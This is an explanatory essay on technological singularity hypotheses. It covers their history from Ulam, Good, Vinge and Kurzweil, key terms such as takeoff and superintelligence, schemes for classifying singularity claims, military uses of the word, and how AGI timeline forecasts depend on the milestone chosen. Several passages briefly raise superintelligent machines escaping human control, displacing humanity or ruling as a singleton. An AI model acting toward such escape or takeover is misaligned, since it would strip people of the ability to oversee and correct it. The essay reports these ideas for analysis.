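# Technological singularity hypotheses: timing, pathways and post-human outcomes

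## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history after which minds more capable than today's humans drive events. Most writers expect those minds to be machines, though some expect enhanced people or software that reproduces human brains. The usual argument is that technology has so far advanced at the pace of human thought, but a more capable mind would invent things faster and could invent minds more capable than itself. A singularity hypothesis is any claim that technology will bring a sharp break in history through such minds. Proponents disagree about the date, the technical route and whether humanity would flourish or die out. Some scientists doubt that the break will come at all.

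### How the idea formed

The term "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with the Hungarian-American mathematician, who had died the year before, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress, he wrote, gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark added to ordinary talk of progress the idea that acceleration might end in a rupture. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not mention intelligent machines here. Just before this remark, he describes von Neumann's worry that later generations might stop caring about abstract science, so the break von Neumann had in mind may have been partly one of values.

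The argument that machines could design ever better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) held that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which later authors still quote, gave the argument its lasting form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

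Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his guess about the method was closer. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks. He also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the sentence without that condition.

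Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used the term "singularity" in its present sense in a 1983 magazine article, and then in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. That essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), quotes Good with his proviso, which Vinge thought far too hopeful. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also disagreed with von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. He named several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks and improvements to human biology, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His main addition to the idea was the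 prediction that the human era would end shortly after the first superhuman intelligence appeared.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. From trend lines, he estimated that the rate at which fundamental technical approaches replace one another doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He used such trends to place the singularity in 2045 (Kurzweil, 2005, *A singularity q + a*). Unlike Vinge, who expected other minds to displace humanity, Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, in a world "that is still human" although no longer bound by biology.

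### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a well-defined value. For example, if y = 1/x, y is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero it has no value. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density. An event horizon surrounds that centre, and no light from behind it reaches an outside observer. Writers on technology have borrowed from both fields, using the mathematical sense to suggest runaway growth and the black hole to suggest a limit to foresight. Kurzweil explained his own use of the word in the second sense, saying that people find it as hard to see past the historical singularity as past an event horizon. He added that physicists have learned a good deal about the inside of black holes by reasoning, and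 that one can reason about the future too.

In one argument, computer speed really would become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that the known laws of physics forbid this, and that finite energy alone would be enough to stop it. He concludes that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits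 on speed and intelligence, so such a process could stop far short of infinity and still leave people a long way behind.

Few authors, then, expect any quantity to become infinite, and Kurzweil expressly denies it. The growth rates in his forecast "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and the break in history exists only from the standpoint of people who cannot keep up. His forecast relies on an exponential curve, which multiplies by the same factor in every period and so has a finite value at every date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, correctly traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, but an exponential curve has no such point. The word is a loose metaphor, which helps explain why it has several competing meanings. When Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity,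 ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In Kurzweil's account, self-improving machines come before the singularity, which begins only when unenhanced people can no longer follow the progress those machines make.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental work. An example would be a single system that could do the work of a tax accountant, a patent lawyer and a laboratory scientist's planner, each about as well as a competent person. A program that only translates is not AGI, however well it translates. Authors set different thresholds for AGI. Chalmers requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower threshold than matching the best human in every profession. Readers can learn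 little from a forecast of AGI unless its author says which threshold applies.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a mind might do better at physics, drug design and military planning than the world's specialists working together. The chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 does not qualify, because it was superhuman at only one game. The term refers to a level of ability, however it is reached, so an enhanced person could in principle qualify. The term also does not specify what makes the mind superior. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high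 speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living.

The loop that Good described is an intelligence explosion, in which ability grows very fast because capable minds build more capable ones. For example, a company might run ten thousand copies of an AI model as researchers. If the copies discover a better way to train models, the company can use it to train their replacement, which then finds the next improvement sooner than they would have. Faster computers alone would not produce this, because a mind can gain speed without gaining insight. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, although each would strengthen the other.

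Takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence. A takeoff lasting from March to August of one year would be fast, and one lasting from 2030 to 2055 would be slow. Vinge leaned towards a fast takeoff and wrote of what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the start. Chalmers allowed decades, to keep his argument cautious, but thought that years would not be an unreasonable guess. The expectation of a fast takeoff is now widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, according to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), an essay in which the futurist Ramez Naam argues the sceptic's side. The length of the takeoff is separate from the date of AGI, so somebody can expect AGI very soon and a slow takeoff after it.

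A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. If a team scanned a living composer's brain and ran the result on a computer, the program would recognise her children, share her dislike of organ music and finish her half-written quartet much as she would have. Kurzweil imagined that billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries would do the scanning. Emulation is easily confused with AI that only borrows ideas from the brain. When asked whether engineers would simply copy a human brain into a supercomputer, Kurzweil preferred to say that they would learn the brain's methods and use them to build better AI. Such an AI would not be an emulation, because it would not reproduce any particular person's brain.

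A post-human civilisation is one in which the most capable and powerful minds are no longer unmodified humans. Humans need not have died out. A state would be post-human if AI systems ran its courts, banks and armies while several billion people lived there in comfort and decided nothing of importance. A world would also be post-human if its leading minds were people with heavily altered brains, or if no people remained. Vinge considered extinction possible but thought it might not be the most frightening outcome, given the many ways humans treat the animals in their power. Kurzweil would probably have resisted the label, because he counted the merged human-machine beings he forecast as human.

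### Why the question has become practical

For most of its history this was a subject for science fiction, internet forums and a handful of academics, as Chalmers complained in 2010. It has since become a practical concern because AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, the first part of Good's loop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge's definition to economists, bankers and policymakers at the October 2026 meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He told them that AI was contributing to its own development and already changing national security (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Clark has an interest in the subject, since his company sells the technology. Governments now discuss superintelligence too, and the defence press treats its arrival as a near-term possibility. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was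 seriously wrong’*, told government and military readers that some experts think it could come as soon as the following year.

Saying that a singularity is coming does little to help an official decide how heavily to guard a data centre or whether a rival state's AI project is a threat. Those decisions depend on when minds beyond today's humans would arrive, how they would come about and what kind of civilisation would follow. If the dangerous step is twenty years away, there is time to negotiate. If the first superhuman minds are people with altered brains, guards at a data centre are of little use. If nobody controls the system that gives a state its lead over a rival, that lead is worth much less. The task is therefore to answer these three questions precisely enough to guide security decisions.

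## Splitting a singularity claim into separate questions

People who disagree about the singularity are often talking about different things. One person may mean the falling price of computing, and another the end of human rule. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) describes how this confusion held up a study he took part in. By 2009 the group knew of many objections to the singularity but could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking. The accounts under attack differed on whether the singularity was an event or a period, what would cause it, how long it would take, and whether the superior minds would be machines or altered humans.

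One way to avoid this confusion is to ask when, how and what separately. "When" covers the date of AGI and the length of the takeoff after it. "How" covers the pathway, meaning the technical means of creating the new minds. "What" covers the kind of civilisation that follows. Other writers divide the subject differently, and their terms are common throughout the literature.

### Earlier attempts to sort the hypotheses

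The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identified three schools of thought about the singularity in a blog essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

Yudkowsky assigns Kurzweil to the accelerating-change school, which holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school expects the future to differ in kind from the past once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds improved by technology will use their new ability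 to improve themselves again. Its strong claim is that each improvement will set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Small differences around that threshold of one have large effects. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, a single improvement starts a chain that totals ten, including the first, before it dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

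Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose somebody forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out any prediction beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow Moore's law once the designers were thinking at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, which is between the strong explosion and event-horizon claims. Predicting that the explosion will continue until it meets physical limits means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon claim rules out.

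A longer list comes from Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found nine meanings of the term in the literature:

- **A. Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **B. Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of further technology.
- **C. Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
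- **D. Emergence of superintelligence:** technology creates minds smarter than humans.
- **E. Prediction horizon:** people cannot foresee what lies beyond a certain point.
- **F. Phase transition:** the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when other minds succeed humanity.
- **G. Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis ends the old pattern.
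- **H. Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow.
- **I. Infinite progress:** some rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time.

Whether a singularity has already happened, and how many times, can depend on which meaning is used. Under meaning H, the singularity may already be over. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit an S-curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint in 1925. Under meaning F, there may have been several singularities, since the economist Robin Hanson treats the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier shifts of the same kind. Hardly anyone defends meaning I.

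Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply across the list. A singularity may be local, if one machine or a small group pulls ahead of everyone else, or global, if the whole economy changes together. It may also be fast or slow, and he distinguishes four timescales: computer operations, hardware development, human life and history. For example, a company's AI overtaking every rival in one weekend would be local and fast, while a worldwide rise in machine labour over sixty years would be global and slow.

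Yudkowsky would not accept the whole list. He dismisses the inflexion point as only a definition, with no premises that lead to a conclusion. That seems too harsh, since LePoire's curve at least dates the turn, and somebody could check that date against later discoveries. But Yudkowsky is right to demand an argument behind each meaning, because nobody can refute a bare definition.

Eden instead looked for what the accounts have in common, and concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at a rising rate in some quantity, such as computations per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours or several decades. Separating these three claims helps locate disagreements. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration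 and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity.

The formula does not fit every case, however. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Imagine a scale on which nearly all humans score between 95 and 105, and machines start at zero and gain five points a year. The machines look stupid for nineteen years, then pass through that range in two. Such a world would have superintelligence, and its inhabitants would experience a sharp break, but progress would not have sped up.

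Eden also separates two scenarios that are both called the singularity. Software becomes superintelligent in the first, while in the second people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. He places Kurzweil in the second, and he blames much of the confusion in the press on mixing up the two.

| Scheme | When | How | What | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's three schools | Accelerating change; intelligence explosion | Nothing specific | Event horizon | Choice of pathway; who holds power afterwards |
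| Sandberg's nine meanings | A, B, C, H, I | Nothing specific | E, F, G | Choice of pathway (D names an event without a date, route or result) |
| Sandberg's two distinctions | Fast or slow | Nothing specific | Local or global | Date of AGI; choice of pathway |
| Eden's formula | Acceleration | Nothing specific | Discontinuity; superintelligence | Length of takeoff; who holds power afterwards |
| Eden's two scenarios | About mid-century for both | Machines or enhanced people | Threat or transcendence | Brain emulation; good machine outcomes; bad human ones |

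The column for "how" is nearly empty. The intelligence explosion belongs under "when" because it is a claim about how quickly ability grows. It is a feedback loop that could run along several pathways. Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain-computer interfaces who design better ones.

Only Eden's two scenarios specify a pathway, and they tie it to an outcome. Eden first calls the machine scenario "often" dystopian and the human one "usually" utopian. His summary drops these qualifications and presents a choice between one of the greatest threats to humanity and its most magnificent transcendence. But an enhanced elite could enslave everyone else, and machines that shared human values could cure diseases.

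### Reasons for and against separating the questions

The questions should be separated partly because they need different evidence and different experts. Test results, spending on computers and the views of AI researchers can help estimate when AGI might arrive. Neuroscientists know more about whether a team could copy a brain, and economists know more about what would happen to wages. Even among claims about timing, evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Sandberg points out that historical growth data probably cannot confirm or refute an intelligence explosion. The data can reveal a process already under way, but the explosion would begin only when machines became capable enough.

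Someone can also answer one question and leave another open. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, distinguishes several ideas that people often confuse. A hard takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives suddenly, does not require machines that improve themselves, because human engineers might make the decisive advance. Self-improvement could also start gradually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a takeoff without a sudden jump. According to the site, alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, no longer use the word "singularity" much, partly because people have used it so inconsistently.

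Finally, one version of the singularity claim can fail without refuting the others. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. The article is one of a group of studies that fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Sandberg notes that population stopped following the curve after 1970. This is a good reason to distrust the curve, but not to doubt that a machine could design a better machine, since the curve was about the number of people.

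The argument against separating the questions is that their answers depend on one another. An analyst who answers each one separately can end up with an impossible combination. For example, the analyst might conclude that superintelligence will arrive in 2031 and that it will come from the genetic selection of embryos, even though the children born from those embryos would still be of nursery-school age that year.

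The pathway also affects the outcome for humans. Chalmers distinguishes AI based on humans, such as an emulated brain, from AI that engineers design from scratch. Human-based AI would probably start with the basic values of the person it came from, while AI designed from scratch would have whatever values its designers managed to give it.

Expectations about the outcome of a singularity can change its date. Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, since holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Fear of a bad outcome speeds up the work if governments reason this way, but slows it down if they agree on a ban.

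These links are a good reason not to treat the answers as independent, but the questions should still be separated first. An analyst cannot see that a date depends on a pathway until they have written the two down separately. They should then record which answers depend on which.

### Taking a claim apart

The analyst first writes out the claim in a sentence or two, using the author's own definitions, then marks each part as when, how or what. Some missing parts will be elsewhere in the author's work. The analyst supplies the rest, as a range of possibilities or simply as "open", and should label them as additions so that nobody later attributes them to the author. Finally, the analyst notes the links between the parts.

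#### Chalmers

Chalmers made the job easy by setting out his argument as numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
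4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does so elsewhere, so our existence may tell us little about how hard intelligence is to produce. In his later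 reply to critics, Chalmers agreed that this and other objections cast enough doubt on the evolutionary argument to make it secondary, and he rested the premise mainly on emulation.

He supports the second premise by pointing to how computer products improve. Once engineers have built a human-level system, they should soon be able to build a better one if they can extend their method.

The third premise, Good's loop, relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the forty-ninth generation after the first is more than a hundred times as capable. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers regards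 diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence for what would happen over dozens of generations of machines.

Chalmers argues that the case for a singularity needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and other abilities that rise with it. This is his reply to people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Which other abilities would rise is a separate question, and the answer affects what the resulting civilisation would be like. He thinks it more plausible that scientific ability would grow in this way than happiness.

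Chalmers's argument is almost entirely about "when", and its time limits are very wide. "Before long" means within centuries, and each "soon after" means within decades. Separately from the argument, Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. If AGI arrived in 2028, that would be earlier than he expected, but the argument's first premise would still be correct.

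The limits are wide, but they still keep the claim from being trivial. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway, with average IQ scores going up about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this comes to 90 points in three hundred years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

Chalmers's argument leaves open how superintelligence would arise. He mentions emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only the last. He counts people with computer implants as artificial, so his conclusion would come true if the first superintelligence were a person with extensive brain implants. "AI++" therefore need not mean a system in a data centre. He also doesn't predict what would follow, and allows for anything from the end of disease to the end of all sentient life.

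Chalmers set out his argument in numbered premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they reject. By his count, seven of the 26 commentaries on his article were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the premises in detail. In one of the other four, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was a long way from human level. Chalmers answered that this might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly within centuries.

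His full claim is that some superintelligence will emerge, by some route, within a few centuries, unless something prevents it, with unknown results. This is a serious philosophical thesis, but it is far too broad to help an official decide how heavily to guard a laboratory next year.

#### Kurzweil

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2030, a singularity in 2045, and a civilisation in which people have merged with their machines. The fifteen years between the two dates are not the length of the takeoff, because 2045 is when he expects unenhanced people to be unable to follow events. That prediction concerns people's place in the world as well as timing, and it gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence. An analyst who needs the length of the takeoff would have to use another source or give a range.

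Kurzweil's date for AI depends on an assumed pathway. According to Chalmers, it relies on estimates of when people will be able to emulate a whole brain. Kurzweil prefers to speak of learning the brain's methods, but either way the timetable depends on progress in brain science. AI companies have since built their leading systems by machine learning, without waiting for a full account of the brain. Kurzweil's date may turn out to be about right even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. In that case, someone who had recorded only the date would wrongly conclude that the reasoning was sound.

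Kurzweil's predicted outcome also depends on a pathway, in which people merge with machines. For people to remain among the leading minds this way, enhanced brains must keep up with machines that have no biological parts. Chalmers suspects they would not, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture imposes further limits. He expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. One can therefore accept Kurzweil's dates but doubt that the world after 2045 would be "still human".

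### "Singularity" in military writing

Security analysts may encounter "singularity" in a sense that none of these schemes includes. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examines Chinese military writing about AI. Some writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to keep up. Commanders would then keep final authority but leave individual decisions to machines they supervised.

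A battlefield singularity does not require AGI, let alone superintelligence. Kania says in a footnote that by "AI" she means narrow AI, which does particular tasks. She also notes that air defence and shipborne ballistic missile defence are already highly automated. A machine that could only track missiles and fire at them might bring about a battlefield singularity, and a superintelligence might appear in peacetime, so we can infer almost nothing about the date of one from the date of the other.

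Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" and doubts that they speak for a consensus. She thinks it unlikely that the PLA will move to full autonomy soon, because its leaders like to keep control at the top. This is consistent with Beijing's repeated public statements, reported by the South China Morning Post, that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions. But a reader who remembered only the title of her report could easily believe that in 2017 Chinese officers were planning for superintelligence.

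Ridvan Bariiev's *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) mixes the civilisational and battlefield senses of "singularity". It introduces the singularity through von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil, and compares it to the arrival of farming. It then states that China is closer to the "singularity" point than any other traditional great power, but supports this with a Chinese passage from 2016 about the tempo of combat, which concerns only the battlefield sense. The paper also credits the passage to China's defence ministry, although its own footnote gives the author as Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

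Splitting Bariiev's claim about China in the same way shows that it slips between two meanings of "singularity" and lacks the evidence needed for either. The claim needs evidence about weapons and command systems if the word means that combat moves faster than humans can make decisions, and evidence about AI laboratories if it means the arrival of minds beyond today's humans.

Bariiev defines singularity warfare as a constantly changing form of war across every domain, with no date, pathway or outcome that anyone could test. He also says that the world after the singularity will be radically unpredictable, yet that the future is becoming easier to project. This is close to the conflict Yudkowsky found between the event-horizon and accelerating-change schools. Bariiev does, however, present the paper as a way to open a discussion and admits that its argument about warfare is weak.

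Chinese officers do not always mean the tempo of combat. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) discuss AI on a par with human intelligence. They expect it to allow faster reactions on the battlefield, but think its acceleration of science and technology would matter more. They also ask whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. They give no date for such AI. The English translator warns that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that at least one Western analyst has read too much into policy documents that use it. Rong and Hu avoid the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation.

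*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), written for a military readership, describes a superintelligent singleton, a single decision-maker in control of all human civilisation. Zweibelson says it could be an AI, a genetically modified human or a person with cybernetic enhancements, and he puts it decades if not centuries away. The "what" is therefore specific, but the "how" is open and the "when" is little more than a guess. A treaty that required a human to approve every missile launch would prevent the singularity that Kania describes but would do very little to prevent Zweibelson's.

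## Choosing a definition of AGI and dating it

The first step in dating a singularity is to estimate when AGI will arrive. To do this, an analyst chooses an observable milestone, selects relevant evidence, assigns probabilities across a range of years, and records what would change the estimate. The choice of milestone needs the most care because it can move the estimated date by decades.

### How far the milestone moves the date

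A milestone is observable if people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had happened. "Machines as intelligent as people" fails that test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and members of the public. It uses a much stricter definition, under which an AGI system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard will not rise as they learn to work with AI.

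In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The word "every" makes this a hard test, because a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers would still fail if good diplomats did better.

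Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults about a milestone that a single success could meet, AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to reach it by 2030. The August 2026 surveys covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. Anthropic asked only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone put it to use.

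These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought the chance was 55%, all of them could answer yes, and the result would be 100%. The public figure excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12–21% of respondents depending on the question. The 39% is equivalent to about a third of all adults surveyed.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, gives a much earlier date. In the group's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks would arrive before 2028.

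| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sacher and colleagues | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect it by 2030 | None |
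| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |

One of the most common errors with figures like these is to confuse different milestones. For example, 91% of the people who build AI expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but that doesn't show that 2050 is far too late. Both forecasts could be right, because a system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still do a bookkeeper's job badly.

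The different milestones do not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. Beating the top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th percentile at 90% of tasks, yet the AI Futures Project gives it an earlier date. Some of the gap arises because the panel's forecasts allow for governments slowing AI down, and because the panel answered half a year earlier. The rest is a real disagreement, and the AI Futures Project's main reason for its early date is evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

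### Wording effects

Answers can move just as far when the milestone barely changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

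Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named one they expected to be among the last automated. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result was not a fluke of one year.

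The forecasts also depended on how respondents were asked to answer. Half named the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would come within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the milestone about tasks, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

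Newer surveys also have wording problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists predict when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and they might agree years after it arrives, or before it exists. The institute has corrected one report that presented a prediction about panellists' opinions as a prediction about the world, as readers noted in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Its June 2026 article also gives two definitions of AGI. The main text sets the threshold at the 90th percentile and covers every occupation, while a footnote describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who quotes the median of 2050 should therefore quote the full definition with it.

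### Uneven ability

AI does not improve evenly, so it may pass the various thresholds for AGI many years apart. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. In the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports the model's score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The model's work was at least as good as a human professional's on only 41.3% of the projects.

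Few people expected AI to succeed at mathematics so early. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would take 17 years to be able to wire a new house and 27 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind, but solving such a problem took only three.

AI ability is uneven even within a single field. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% reliability completes half of the tasks that take a human expert ten hours. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon is about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's own set, so the same model would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take an expert 200 hours. Its author had expected a factor of only about four. On tasks picked at random from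 the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's set.

If there were only ten occupations, and AI mastered one in 2026 and another every two years after that, it would match people in half of them by 2034 and in all ten by 2044. People who agreed on all these facts could still date AGI to 2026, 2034 or 2044, depending on their definition. It is more useful to date abilities such as doing AI research or planning a cyberattack separately, choosing the ones that matter to the decision at hand.

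### What the evidence can show

#### Surveys

Surveys show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree, and they can cover milestones that nobody yet knows how to measure. But AI researchers may have no particular skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. Their forecasts about mathematics have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but AI solved one in September 2026.

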